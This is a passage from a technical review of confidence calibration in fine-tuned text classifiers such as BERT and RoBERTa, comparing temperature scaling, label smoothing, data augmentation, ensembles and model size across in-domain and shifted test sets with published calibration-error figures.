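On MNLI, the in-domain temperature was close to the best one and removed about half or more of the calibration error. On TwitterPPDB, it was far too low and removed less than a fifth. On HellaSWAG, RoBERTa's best temperature was 2.77, but its in-domain temperature was only 1.10, which in the four-ending example gives a confidence of 0.89 instead of 0.55. BERT's in-domain temperature for HellaSWAG was slightly below 1, so it raised confidences that were already too high.

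A temperature fitted on one data source can leave a model overconfident on another. Suppose a two-label classifier always gives its preferred label a logit 3 higher than the other, so its confidence is always 95%. If it is right 85% of the time on the data it was trained for, T = 1.73 lowers its confidence to match. If it is right only 70% of the time on new data, with the same logits, it needs T = 3.54, and the old temperature would leave it 15 points overconfident. Because the logits are identical in both cases, the right temperature can't be chosen from them alone and requires labels from the new source.

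Desai and Durrett suggest that the best temperature may be closely related to the degree of distribution shift. If so, the shift to TwitterPPDB was larger than the shift to MNLI, even though both models lost less accuracy on TwitterPPDB.

The published temperatures call for some caution. Dividing logits by 0.99 changes a four-way confidence by less than half a point, which can hardly explain why BERT's ECE on SWAG fell from 2.49 points to 0.85. Perhaps 0.99 is an average over five runs that needed different corrections. BERT's temperature of 3.61 on HellaSWAG is hard to reconcile with its uncorrected ECE of only 2.24 points on the development half of that dataset, where the best temperature was probably close to 1. The two halves of the dataset may have needed very different corrections.

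### Fitting the temperature on the new source

A few hundred labelled examples can be enough to find a suitable temperature. Pall and Yadav (2026), in *Cross-Platform Generalisation Failure in Mental Health Natural Language Processing*, fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and two related models on 35,556 posts labelled as normal, depression, anxiety or stress. They then tested them on comments from Reddit and on tweets. They fitted a separate temperature for each platform on a tenth of its test set, 625 comments or 286 tweets, and measured the corrected error on the rest:

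| Test data | Model | ECE before | Fitted T | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | BERT | 22.5 | 4.31 | 5.7 |
| | RoBERTa | 22.1 | 3.88 | 7.0 |
| Twitter | BERT | 50.8 | 8.04 | 2.7 |
| | RoBERTa | 50.9 | 9.52 | 1.8 |

Before correction, both models had an in-domain ECE of about 6 points. The calibration errors on tweets are far larger than any that Desai and Durrett found for BERT or RoBERTa, but the labels changed along with the platform. The new test sets were labeled with emotions, which Pall and Yadav converted into their own categories, counting fear as anxiety and anger as stress. They found similar losses with three other groupings of the categories and concluded that the conversion had not caused them. But all four groupings start from the same emotion labels, so the comparison cannot show whether a sad tweet should count as a sign of depression.

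RoBERTa's corrected ECE on the tweets is only 1.8 points, but the model is still right only 46% of the time. A temperature of 9.52 also brings its confidences closer together. If the other three labels share the remaining probability equally, a confidence of 99.9% becomes 44% and 90% becomes 32%. The corrected confidences reflect the model's low accuracy on tweets, but they do little to show which of its answers to trust.

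Pall and Yadav therefore also used the same labelled examples for more fine-tuning. They measured the result by AUC, the chance that a model scores a random post from a category above a random post from outside it. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%. RoBERTa's AUC on tweets rose from 61% to 81% with fine-tuning, while temperature scaling left it almost unchanged. But in the same single run, its ECE was 6.1 points after fine-tuning and 0.7 after temperature scaling. Someone with 300 labelled tweets would probably gain more from fine-tuning, and could then correct the new model's confidence with examples set aside for that.

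Without new labels, a user could instead fit the temperature on old examples, giving more weight to those that resemble the new texts. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) sets out two conditions for this reweighting: the same text must get the same label in both sources, and every kind of new text must also occur among the old examples. TwitterPPDB may violate the first condition by using a different standard for paraphrases. HellaSWAG violates the second because it includes WikiHow articles and the old examples do not.

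### How label smoothing works

Label smoothing acts during training. An ordinary target gives the correct label a probability of 1 and every other label 0. Desai and Durrett moved a share α of the probability to the other labels:

$$q_k = \begin{cases} 1-\alpha & \text{for the correct label} \\ \alpha/(K-1) & \text{for each of the other } K-1 \text{ labels} \end{cases}$$

With α = 0.1 and three labels, the target [1, 0, 0] becomes [0.9, 0.05, 0.05]. Many studies instead use a formula that spreads α over all the labels, including the correct one. With that formula, α = 0.1 gives [0.933, 0.033, 0.033], which is slightly less smoothing.

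The training loss becomes −Σ q_k ln p_k, which is lowest when the probabilities equal the smoothed target. This happens when the correct logit exceeds each of the others by ln(0.9/0.05), or about 2.9, and larger gaps raise the loss. Doubling the soccer pair's logits, which reduced the ordinary loss, raises the smoothed loss from 0.46 to 0.80, because it makes the two wrong labels far less probable than their 5% targets.

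This limit has a cost. Take a group of examples that the network cannot tell apart, in which one label is correct with probability *a*. The confidence that minimises the smoothed loss is

$$(1-\alpha)\,a + \frac{\alpha\,(1-a)}{K-1}.$$

With three labels and α = 0.1, a classifier trained with label smoothing on unlimited data would learn a confidence of 0.645 for a label that is correct 70% of the time, and 0.9 for one that is always correct. Label smoothing therefore makes the classifier underconfident even with unlimited data, and it reduces confidence most where the model is most reliable.

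### Where label smoothing helped

At the accuracies of BERT and RoBERTa on SNLI, QQP and SWAG, the formula predicts that a model which would otherwise be perfectly calibrated should be 7 to 9 points underconfident. Desai and Durrett's results are close to that, with in-domain errors of 6 to 10 points:

| Test data | BERT: ordinary targets | BERT: smoothed targets | RoBERTa: ordinary targets | RoBERTa: smoothed targets |
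|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 2.54 | 7.12 | 1.93 | 6.38 |
| QQP | 2.71 | 6.33 | 2.33 | 6.11 |
| SWAG | 2.49 | 10.01 | 1.76 | 8.81 |
| MNLI | 7.03 | 3.74 | 3.62 | 4.50 |
| TwitterPPDB | 8.51 | 6.30 | 9.55 | 8.91 |
| HellaSWAG | 12.62 | 5.73 | 11.93 | 2.14 |

Label smoothing lowers confidence whether or not the model is right, so it helps only when the model is substantially overconfident. RoBERTa's calibration error on HellaSWAG was about 12 points, and smoothing removed most of it. On MNLI, smoothing raised RoBERTa's error from 3.62 to 4.50 points, probably by turning slight overconfidence into underconfidence. Temperature scaling gave lower error than smoothing on MNLI for both BERT and RoBERTa.

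The figure of 2.14 comes from the half of HellaSWAG on which both models were worse calibrated. Desai and Durrett published no corrected results for the other half, where label smoothing would have had much less miscalibration to correct.

Desai and Durrett also applied temperature scaling to the smoothed models, which worsened their in-domain calibration. RoBERTa's ECE on SNLI rose from 6.38 points to 8.70. This is surprising because a temperature below 1 should reduce underconfidence, and their search included T = 1, which would have left the error unchanged. Calibration also worsened on MNLI but improved on TwitterPPDB, as one would expect if the temperatures were above 1. Desai and Durrett do not explain these results, which are therefore weak evidence that temperature scaling cannot repair a smoothed model.

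The earlier case for label smoothing came from models that were much more overconfident. Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019), in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, compared it with temperature scaling on two image classifiers and a system translating English into German:

| Task | Uncorrected ECE | With temperature scaling | With label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images in 100 categories (CIFAR-100) | 15.0 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
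| Images in 1,000 categories (ImageNet) | 7.1 | 2.2 | 3.5 |
| Translation, next word or word piece | 5.6 | 1.8 | 1.9 |

Label smoothing worsened the calibration of BERT and RoBERTa in-domain on SNLI, QQP and SWAG, although it had improved the calibration of other models that were also tested in-domain. BERT and RoBERTa started with a calibration error of only 2 or 3 points, so there was little overconfidence to remove.

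Much larger language models can also be overconfident. In *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025) found that fine-tuning open models to follow instructions made their calibration considerably worse, and that label smoothing could prevent this. The method was much less effective in some settings, which they attribute to how a model's capacity for overconfidence relates to the sizes of its internal vectors and vocabulary.

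### Later work on correction under distribution shift

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, found a simple change that makes temperature scaling of image classifiers hold up better on new data. When fitting the temperature, they added photos of textures unrelated to the task, about a tenth as many as the ordinary held-out images. They trained 420 models on eight tasks, including chest X-rays, mammograms and wildlife photos, and tested them on images from other places, scanners or populations.

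Calibration on the shifted images improved for all eight tasks, even those whose images looked nothing like the textures. Temperature scaling with this addition did at least as well as a more complicated method designed for distribution shift. A likely reason is that a confident answer to an irrelevant photo is never justified, so including such photos raises the temperature.

This again often made in-domain calibration worse, sometimes substantially. Roschewitz and colleagues saw the same pattern when they fine-tuned large pretrained image models, whose training is closer to BERT's, but not when they averaged the predictions of several models. They tested no text classifiers, so it is unknown whether irrelevant sentences would have the same effect on BERT. A higher temperature would have helped on TwitterPPDB and HellaSWAG, but on MNLI RoBERTa needed a temperature only slightly above its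 in-domain one, so a larger increase could easily have made it underconfident.

Roschewitz and colleagues also compared training methods. Without any correction after training, combining label smoothing with a second penalty on confident predictions usually gave the best calibration under shift. With a correction such as temperature scaling, no special training method was consistently better than ordinary cross-entropy.

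*Diffusion-Inspired Reconfiguration of Transformers for Uncertainty Calibration* (Dao, Pham and colleagues, 2026) presents DIRECTOR, a method that changes the network itself. A Transformer passes its representation of a text through a stack of different layers. DIRECTOR replaces the stack with one small network that runs repeatedly. At each step, this network produces a normal distribution over possible representations instead of a single one, so uncertainty can carry through to the final answer. The network is trained both to imitate the original layers and to predict the correct labels.

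The main language test of DIRECTOR used CoLA, in which a model judges whether sentences are grammatically acceptable, with a separate set of sentences for testing under shift. DIRECTOR reduced the ECE of an ordinary Transformer from 26.4 points to 23.9 in-domain and from 32.0 to 28.7 under shift. For a Transformer already designed to represent uncertainty, it reduced ECE from 19.0 to 12.9 in-domain and from 23.3 to 17.5 under shift, though results varied widely between runs.

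These improvements involved no trade-off between in-domain and shifted data, but the models were small five-layer Transformers, and their errors remained far above those of BERT and RoBERTa on SNLI. Temperature scaling did slightly better in-domain on the ordinary Transformer, with 23.2 points. Dao and colleagues did not test it under shift because it is meant for in-domain use, so their results do not show whether DIRECTOR would beat it under shift.

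DIRECTOR's most striking result was on a large pretrained network fine-tuned for CIFAR-10, an image dataset with ten categories, where it cut ECE from 18.0 points to 1.6. The original network was right 97.9% of the time, so overconfidence can account for only about 2 of the 18 points, and the rest must be underconfidence. A temperature below 1 might have removed much of that underconfidence, but Dao and colleagues compare DIRECTOR only with the uncorrected network. They tried only one large pretrained language model, a 494-million-parameter version of Qwen-2.5 fine-tuned on movie reviews. They replaced only its last three layers, and the in-domain error fell from 5.9 points to 5.5.

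## Topic classification with a few thousand training examples

Desai and Durrett's smallest training set, SWAG, has more than 73,000 questions, but someone sorting their own documents by topic will often have far fewer labelled examples. In *Calibrated Language Model Fine-Tuning for In- and Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020), Kong, Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned BERT for topic classification on 7,000 to 23,000 texts and found it badly overconfident in-domain.

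### BERT on six sets of topics

Their opening example comes from 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online discussion posts on subjects such as hockey, cryptography and motorcycles. They trained BERT and a small convolutional network to tell 15 of the groups apart. BERT's accuracy was 87.4% and the small network's was 83.9%, but BERT's ECE was 9.5 points, compared with 4.0 for the small network. The small network's mean confidence was therefore at most 87.9%, while BERT's may have been as high as 96.9%. BERT was more accurate but also more overconfident, as Guo and colleagues' results on image networks had suggested.

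Kong and colleagues then ran the same test on three datasets, using each one both whole and with some topics left out. The other two datasets are Web of Science, which sorts scientific articles into 134 fields, and questions from the website Yahoo! Answers. The figures are averages over five runs, with accuracy in per cent and ECE in points:

| Dataset | Topics | Training examples | Accuracy | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling |
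|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups, part | 15 | 7,010 | 87.42 | 9.24 | 4.42 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 20 | 9,051 | 84.55 | 11.61 | 8.17 |
| Web of Science, part | 100 | 16,794 | 81.94 | 6.81 | 3.63 |
| Web of Science | 134 | 22,552 | 79.40 | 6.74 | 4.43 |
| Yahoo, part | 8 | 16,000 | 73.58 | 10.11 | 5.18 |
| Yahoo | 10 | 20,000 | 71.89 | 10.54 | 4.24 |

Even the lowest ECE here is about two and a half times BERT's highest in-domain ECE in Desai and Durrett's main results. Temperature scaling lowered ECE in every case, but only to between 3.6 and 8.2 points, compared with about 1 point for BERT on inference, paraphrase and commonsense questions.

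The newsgroups are the most extreme case. If BERT was overconfident at every confidence level, its confidences on the 15 groups implied an error rate of about 3.3%, but its actual error rate was 12.6%, nearly four times as high. On the full Web of Science set, it made only about 1.5 times as many errors as its confidences implied.

The way the data are split may cause part of the trouble with the newsgroups. According to *The 20 newsgroups text dataset*, a documentation page for the machine-learning library scikit-learn, the standard training posts come from before a certain date and the test posts from after it. Kong and colleagues' training and development sets total 11,314 posts, the size of the standard training set, so their test posts are probably later ones. Classifiers also learn to recognise headers, signatures and the names of people who were posting at the time, according to the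 same page. These clues would work less well on later posts than on the development posts, so a temperature fitted on the development posts would be too low for the test posts.

An earlier result fits this explanation. Guo and colleagues trained a three-layer news classifier on the same newsgroup posts, and its calibration error after temperature scaling was 4.11 points, the highest of their 19 combinations of model and dataset. However, the date split applies only to the newsgroups, so it can't explain why BERT was also poorly calibrated on the other two datasets.

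### Training-set size, number of labels and repetition

The two studies of 2020 used the same size of BERT under very different conditions:

| | Desai and Durrett | Kong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 73,547 to 549,368 | 7,010 to 22,552 |
| Possible labels | 2 to 4 | 8 to 134 |
| Passes over the data | at most 3 | at most 10, or 5 for Yahoo |
| BERT's learning rate | 0.00002 | 0.00005, or 0.00001 for Yahoo |
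| Input | pairs of sentences, scenes with endings | posts, articles and questions |
| BERT's in-domain ECE | 2.5 to 2.7 | 6.7 to 11.6 |

Because all of these conditions changed together, we cannot tell from the comparison which of them made BERT overconfident. Kong and colleagues attribute the overconfidence to over-parameterisation, since a model with so much capacity easily overfits a limited set of labelled examples. But Desai and Durrett's BERT had the same 110 million parameters, so capacity alone cannot be the cause. If their explanation is right, overconfidence depends on capacity relative to the amount of labelled data.

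The number of labels seems unlikely to explain much of the miscalibration. BERT had its lowest ECE on Web of Science, which has the most topics and only about 168 training examples for each. On Yahoo, with at most 10 topics and 2,000 training examples for each, its ECE was above 10 points. Going from 100 to 134 fields in Web of Science made almost no difference. These comparisons are rough, because the datasets also differ in difficulty and Yahoo had its own training settings.

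Kim, Na and colleagues (2023) provide better evidence about the number of examples in *Bag of Tricks for In-Distribution Calibration of Pretrained Transformers*. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on three datasets with 4,900 to 9,100 training examples, then on a tenth of each. ECE was 1.1 to 1.8 times as high with the smaller training sets, for both models on all three datasets. On 20 Newsgroups, one of the datasets, BERT's ECE with all the training data was 9.98 points. Kim and colleagues used a learning rate a fifth as high as Kong and colleagues', so the earlier result did not depend on the higher learning rate.

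On TREC, another of the datasets, RoBERTa's ECE was 2.41 points with all the training data. This is less reassuring than its similar ECE of 1.93 on SNLI, because it got just 2.6% of the TREC questions wrong. If it was overconfident throughout, its mean confidence on TREC was about 99.8%, which means its confidence was close to 100% for almost every answer. On SNLI its error rate was 8.8%, so its confidences there must have allowed for most of its mistakes.

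Repeated training on the same examples may also contribute to miscalibration. In ten passes over 7,010 newsgroup posts, BERT processes about 70,000 texts, compared with up to 1.6 million in three passes over SNLI. It therefore trained for much less time on the newsgroups but may have seen each post more than three times as often as each SNLI example.

Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, varied the number of training messages and the number of passes over them. They trained Laya, a classifier built on the large version of ModernBERT, on messages that a language model had written and labelled. With four passes over 143 to 2,818 messages, ECE ranged from 4.1 to 9.6 points and didn't fall steadily as the data grew. Increasing the number of passes over the same 143 messages to 54 raised ECE from 6.7 points to 20.6, while accuracy improved by only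 1.9 points. Twenty passes over 564 messages raised ECE from 5.3 points to 13.1. They ran each of these longer trainings only once, and Laya's training procedure fits its own temperatures, using just 14 messages in the smallest case. Still, the large increases suggest that training on a small dataset for many passes harms calibration more than the dataset's small size does.

More training data may even make a model's uncertainty less informative on unfamiliar text. Ulmer, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2022), in *Exploring Predictive Uncertainty and Calibration in NLP*, trained Danish BERT models to find names in 1,000, 2,000 or 4,000 news sentences, then tested them on tweets. Uncertainty was the best guide to which predictions had a high loss in the models trained on the least data. This result is about telling right answers from wrong ones, which is different from calibration. Ulmer and colleagues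 speculate that fine-tuning makes a model forget features that would otherwise have made it uncertain.

### Blended and perturbed examples

Kong and colleagues proposed a remedy that adds two artificial versions of each training text. They make both by slightly changing the text's input embedding, the numbers that represent its tokens before BERT's first layer, so neither version corresponds to a readable sentence.

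The first version blends the original with another training text picked at random. If the original is a hockey post and the other is a baseball post, the method changes each number in the hockey post's embedding by at most 0.0001, in the direction that brings BERT's internal representation of it closer to that of the baseball post. The label becomes 90% hockey and 10% baseball, and BERT learns to predict this mixture.

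To make the perturbed version, the method changes the embedding by up to 0.001, ten times as much, in the direction that most increases BERT's loss on the correct label. Earlier research suggested that this direction leads away from the region where real data lie. BERT learns to give every topic the same probability on these examples, which represent texts unlike its training data.

The loss for each text is the sum of three terms with equal weight:

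$$-\ln p_y(x) \;+\; D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(y' \,\|\, p(x')\bigr) \;-\; H\bigl(p(x'')\bigr)$$

The first term is cross-entropy on the original text x with label y. In the second term, x′ is the blended version, y′ is its mixed label, and D_KL measures how far BERT's probabilities are from that label. In the third term, x″ is the perturbed version and H is entropy, which is highest when all the probabilities are equal.

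With this method, BERT's ECE fell to between 3.0 and 4.4 points, and its accuracy changed by less than 0.4 points. The method had the lowest ECE of the nine tested on five of the six sets of topics. Its margin over the next best method was 1.7 points on the 20 newsgroups and less than 0.7 on the other four. On the full Yahoo set, a simple penalty on confident predictions had a lower ECE, at 2.96 points against 3.42.

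Label smoothing also worked well here, reducing ECE to between 3.6 and 6.2 points, because BERT was much more overconfident in-domain than in Desai and Durrett's experiment.

Kong and colleagues also tested each kind of artificial example separately on the newsgroups. For the blended examples alone, they tried several limits on how far each number could move:

| Artificial examples | 15 groups: accuracy | 15 groups: ECE | 20 groups: accuracy | 20 groups: ECE |
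|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.42 | 9.24 | 84.55 | 11.61 |
| Perturbed only | 86.48 | 6.51 | 83.90 | 7.98 |
| Blended only, limit 0.0001 | 87.93 | 4.48 | 85.12 | 6.76 |
| Blended only, limit 0.001 | 88.29 | 3.52 | 85.69 | 4.43 |
| Blended only, limit 0.01 | 88.73 | 2.77 | 85.60 | 5.00 |
| Both, limit 0.0001 | 87.44 | 3.69 | 84.53 | 4.43 |

They conclude that blended and perturbed examples complement each other. For in-domain calibration, this is true only at the smallest limits. With a limit of 0.001, training with blended examples alone matched or beat the full method on ECE and was about a point more accurate. Choosing the limit from test results somewhat favors blended examples alone, but the perturbed examples do not seem necessary for in-domain calibration.

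The blended examples are closely related to label smoothing. Because the second text is random, the 10% is spread over all the topics on average, much as in a smoothed target. If the changes to the embedding had no effect, training on blended examples would amount to label smoothing. With the changes limited to 0.0001, the results are similar, at 4.48 and 6.76 points against 4.35 and 6.15 for label smoothing. Larger changes did better than label smoothing on both sets of groups.

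### Two meanings of out-of-domain calibration

The perturbed examples make more difference on topics absent from the training examples. Kong and colleagues call calibration on these topics out-of-distribution calibration, but it differs from what Desai and Durrett measured on MNLI, tweets and HellaSWAG.

Desai and Durrett's new data had the same possible labels as the training data, so every example still had a correct label and confidence could match accuracy. Kong and colleagues trained BERT on 15 newsgroups and tested it on posts from the other five, which discuss Christianity, guns, the Middle East, politics and religion. None of the 15 labels, which include atheism, is correct for a post about Christianity. They want the model's output for such posts to be as uncertain as possible, with a probability of 1/K for each of the K labels.

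A model that gives every label the same probability can still be miscalibrated. RoBERTa was right on 79% of the MNLI pairs, so it would have been about 45 points underconfident if it had given each of the three labels a probability of one third. On unseen topics, accuracy is always zero, but with 15 labels the highest probability cannot be below 6.7%, so confidence can never match accuracy exactly.

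*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) similarly distinguishes semantic shift, such as new classes, from background shift, such as a new source or style. Across 14 pairs of English datasets, methods based on the classifier's confidence were better at detecting semantic shift, while methods based on how probable a language model finds the text were better at detecting background shift. Both kinds of method generally failed on datasets that researchers had designed to be difficult.

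Kong and colleagues measure how well a classifier detects texts on unseen topics by flagging every text for which its confidence is below a threshold. They then compute the F1 score, which combines the share of unseen-topic texts caught with the share of flags that are correct. They average this over 50 thresholds up to 0.5 and report it out of 100. The usual measure, AUROC, depends only on whether unseen-topic texts get lower confidence than familiar ones. A classifier that gives familiar texts 90% or more and unseen-topic texts 80% to 85% has a perfect AUROC, but it scores zero on Kong and colleagues' measure because its confidence never falls below any of the thresholds.

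BERT scored 2.7 on posts from the five unseen newsgroups, meaning it rarely gave them a confidence below one half. The full method raised the score to 9.7. On movie reviews, which are much less like newsgroup posts, the full method raised the score from 21.7 to 63.9, compared with 43.9 without the perturbed examples. Temperature scaling also raised the score in all six tests, because lowering every confidence brings more of the unseen texts below the threshold. Kong and colleagues nevertheless write that temperature scaling cannot improve calibration on unseen topics.

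### Confidence penalties, altered texts and ensembles

Kim and colleagues looked only at in-domain calibration, and compared three kinds of method that had mostly been developed for images. They used 20 Newsgroups, TREC, which sorts questions into six types, and SST-2, which sorts sentences from movie reviews into positive and negative. They trained for ten passes and averaged over five runs. RoBERTa's ECE was:

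| Method | TREC, all data | TREC, 10% | SST-2, all data | SST-2, 10% | Newsgroups, all data | Newsgroups, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 2.41 | 4.08 | 4.13 | 7.42 | 9.51 | 11.37 |
| Label smoothing | 2.06 | 3.37 | 3.75 | 6.03 | 9.81 | 11.36 |
| Brier loss | 1.80 | 2.69 | 2.95 | 7.15 | 7.06 | 7.21 |
| Brier loss and entropy penalty | 1.35 | 2.48 | 3.21 | 5.68 | 6.75 | 6.62 |
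| Random word edits | 1.87 | 2.83 | 2.95 | 5.01 | 8.69 | 10.52 |
| MixUp | 1.55 | 2.23 | 3.61 | 6.46 | 8.72 | 11.22 |
| Ensemble | 2.09 | 2.89 | 3.10 | 4.88 | 7.90 | 7.51 |
| Combination | 2.78 | 3.24 | 1.56 | 2.36 | 3.67 | 2.00 |

Among the penalties, replacing cross-entropy with the Brier score as the training loss helped most on its own. The Brier score rewards inflated logits less than cross-entropy does. Doubling the logits of the soccer pair from SNLI lowers cross-entropy by 0.052 but the Brier loss by only 0.005. Adding an entropy penalty, which rewards less confident predictions, usually helped a little more. With only a tenth of the data, though, the Brier loss reduced RoBERTa's accuracy on SST-2 from 91.2% to 89.5%.

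Kim and colleagues found that label smoothing did not improve RoBERTa's calibration on the newsgroups data, and that adding an entropy penalty to cross-entropy barely helped. Kong and colleagues had found that each method nearly halved BERT's calibration error on the same data. The two studies tuned the methods differently. Kim and colleagues tuned for accuracy, which led to an entropy penalty of 0.001, while Kong and colleagues tried strengths from 0.05 to 5 and kept the one with the lowest ECE on development data.

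Altering the training texts improved calibration when the alterations were varied enough. Random word edits (replacing, deleting, swapping and inserting words) reduced ECE in all six columns, as did MixUp, which averages BERT-style representations of two texts along with their labels. Inserting random punctuation, a milder change, raised ECE in three of the columns.

Kim and colleagues built an ensemble by fine-tuning several copies of RoBERTa and averaging their probabilities. The copies start from the same pretrained weights, so they differ at first only in a newly added layer. The ensemble cut ECE by about a third when trained on a tenth of the data, but by a quarter or less when trained on all of it. Kim and colleagues found that the copies' predictions differed less after training on the full data, which leaves less for averaging to correct.

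The final recipe combines the Brier loss, the entropy penalty, MixUp and an ensemble. It worked best where ordinary fine-tuning had left RoBERTa most overconfident, but it slightly raised ECE on TREC with all the data, where RoBERTa made few mistakes. Even with only two copies of the model in the ensemble, the recipe doubles training and prediction time.

Kim and colleagues did not compare the recipe with temperature scaling. On the newsgroups the recipe is probably better, since it reduced BERT's ECE to 3.62 points, compared with 8.17 for Kong and colleagues' temperature-scaled BERT. On the movie reviews its advantage is doubtful, because RoBERTa with the full recipe had an ECE of 1.56 points, close to the 1.84 that Guo and colleagues' older classifier reached on the same reviews with temperature scaling alone.

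## Comparing small and large pretrained models

Desai and Durrett tested only the base versions of BERT and RoBERTa, so they could not show how model size affects calibration. Guo and colleagues had found that larger image networks were more overconfident. Dan and Roth (2021), in *On the Effects of Transformer Size on In- and Out-of-Domain Calibration*, fine-tuned five sizes of BERT to check whether the same was true of it. Xiao, Liang and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Pre-trained Language Models*, compared five families of models in two sizes each. Both studies found that larger models tend to be better calibrated out-of-domain, but usually not in-domain.

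### BERT from 4 million to 110 million parameters

Dan and Roth's smallest BERT, Tiny, has 2 layers, a vector of 128 numbers for each token and 4 million parameters. The largest, Base, is the size that Desai and Durrett used, with 110 million parameters. All five share the same architecture and pretraining data. Dan and Roth added ALBERT, which has as many layers as Base but reuses the same weights in all of them, so it needs only 12 million parameters. They fine-tuned each model five times, for two to four passes over the data, and averaged the results. These are the in-domain ECEs before any correction:

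| Model | Layers / vector size | SNLI | MNLI | CoLA | SST-2 | QQP | TwitterPPDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 2 / 128 | 2.61 | 3.61 | 2.25 | 4.49 | 3.06 | 6.27 |
| Mini | 4 / 256 | 3.64 | 4.75 | 4.25 | 7.07 | 2.79 | 5.06 |
| Small | 4 / 512 | 3.63 | 4.28 | 7.42 | 7.64 | 3.87 | 5.74 |
| Medium | 8 / 512 | 4.46 | 4.79 | 4.78 | 7.83 | 3.08 | 6.66 |
| Base | 12 / 768 | 2.70 | 4.72 | 4.31 | 8.07 | 1.54 | 5.73 |
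| ALBERT | 12 / 768 | 0.86 | 3.29 | 4.90 | 4.73 | 1.03 | 3.17 |

Tiny had a lower ECE than Base on four of the six datasets, although it was 7 to 14 points less accurate on them. Averaged over all six, ECE rose from 3.7 points for Tiny to 5.4 for Small, then fell to 4.5 for Base, so calibration did not get steadily worse with size. Medium was worse calibrated than Base on five of the six. After temperature scaling, Tiny and Base each had the lower ECE on three datasets.

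Tiny's low calibration error on CoLA, the test of grammatical acceptability, is also less impressive than it looks. About 70% of CoLA's sentences are acceptable, and Tiny was right 69.4% of the time, so it did no better than a classifier that always answers "acceptable" with 70% confidence. The test set has only 532 sentences, so even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of roughly 2 points by chance.

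ALBERT is better evidence in favor of small models. It had the lowest average ECE, 3.0 points, and its accuracy was within two points of Base's on every dataset. ALBERT is as deep as Base, so its result suggests that the number of parameters matters less than how a model uses them.

Out-of-domain, the larger models did better:

| Shift | Model | Accuracy | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling | ECE with label smoothing |
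|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI → MNLI | Tiny | 47.73 | 19.64 | 18.34 | 3.65 |
| | Mini | 56.57 | 15.61 | 12.92 | 6.17 |
| | Small | 57.61 | 14.55 | 11.16 | 6.82 |
| | Medium | 63.13 | 15.43 | 9.38 | 6.91 |
| | Base | 69.88 | 7.25 | 4.06 | 4.98 |
| | ALBERT | 67.09 | 8.36 | 8.13 | 4.18 |
| QQP → TwitterPPDB | Tiny | 85.95 | 8.89 | 7.70 | 5.07 |
| | Mini | 86.34 | 10.03 | 8.07 | 5.28 |
| | Small | 86.94 | 9.01 | 7.50 | 6.32 |
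| | Medium | 86.58 | 8.84 | 7.62 | 5.37 |
| | Base | 87.35 | 7.59 | 7.09 | 7.06 |
| | ALBERT | 86.86 | 8.05 | 7.69 | 6.78 |

The base model's calibration errors of 7.25 and 7.59 points are close to the 7.03 and 8.51 that Desai and Durrett found for BERT. Larger models have much lower errors on MNLI but only slightly lower errors on the tweets, where all six models are within 2.5 points of each other.

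Dan and Roth also trained on MNLI and TwitterPPDB directly, which shows how much of the out-of-domain error comes from the change of source. After temperature scaling, Base's error on MNLI was 0.82 points when it had trained on MNLI and 4.06 when it had trained on SNLI. Its error on TwitterPPDB was 3.40 points when it had trained on that dataset and 7.09 when it had not. Nearly half of the error on tweets therefore remained after training on them, so something about the dataset, perhaps its debatable labels, makes calibration hard.

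Label smoothing reversed the ranking, leaving Tiny with the lowest error on both shifts. Tiny's reported accuracy on MNLI rose from 47.73% to 56.57% with smoothing, but the second figure may be a copying error, since it is exactly Mini's accuracy without smoothing. Dan and Roth write that smoothing made every model more accurate out-of-domain, but Tiny's accuracy on the tweets fell from 85.95% to 85.57%.

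### Five families in base and large versions

Xiao and colleagues compared BERT and RoBERTa with three other model families. XLNet learns to predict words in a shuffled order, ELECTRA learns to spot words that a second model has swapped into a text, and DeBERTa modifies RoBERTa's architecture. The base versions have 109 to 140 million parameters and the large ones 335 to 350 million. The training text totaled 16 gigabytes for BERT, 85 for DeBERTa and 161 for each of the other three.

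For sentiment, Xiao and colleagues trained the models on IMDb film reviews and tested them out of domain on Yelp restaurant reviews. For commonsense questions, they trained on SWAG and tested on HellaSWAG. For inference, they trained on MNLI and tested on SNLI, the reverse of Desai and Durrett's setup. They fine-tuned each model six times and published results for 120 combinations of model, size, correction method and training loss. They present the calibration errors only in charts.

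All five model families were worse calibrated out-of-domain. This finding is more convincing because Xiao and colleagues reversed Desai and Durrett's inference test, training on MNLI and testing on SNLI. MNLI is the harder dataset. Dan and Roth's Base model, trained and tested on each, got 84% on MNLI and 89% on SNLI. Desai and Durrett had therefore tested their models on sentences that were both unfamiliar and harder, and the difficulty alone might have explained the miscalibration. Xiao and colleagues' models were still worse calibrated out-of-domain, even though the SNLI sentences were easier.

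BERT had the highest in-domain ECE of the five on all three tasks, which Xiao and colleagues tentatively attribute to its smaller pretraining corpus. XLNet's ECE rose most under shift. ELECTRA had the lowest ECE, or close to it, on every task both in-domain and out-of-domain. Xiao and colleagues suggest this is because ELECTRA learns from every word of its pretraining text instead of only the masked ones, and because it never sees artificial mask symbols. They lacked the resources to pretrain their own models, so these explanations remain untested.

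ELECTRA also did best on a measure of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The measure is the share of all pairs of answers in which a wrong answer gets more confidence than a right one, so lower is better. It favours accurate models. If confidence were assigned at random, a model with a 20% error rate would score 8% and one with a 10% error rate would score 4.5%. ELECTRA made the fewest errors of the five models, so its accuracy may explain part of its lead.

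On sentiment and inference, the large versions were slightly worse calibrated than the base versions in-domain but better calibrated out-of-domain. On commonsense questions, they were clearly better in-domain too. Xiao and colleagues interpret this as evidence that larger models estimate their own uncertainty better when they reason. A simpler possibility is that there was more room for improvement on SWAG, the commonsense dataset, since Desai and Durrett's BERT made about twice as many errors there as on SNLI, an inference dataset.

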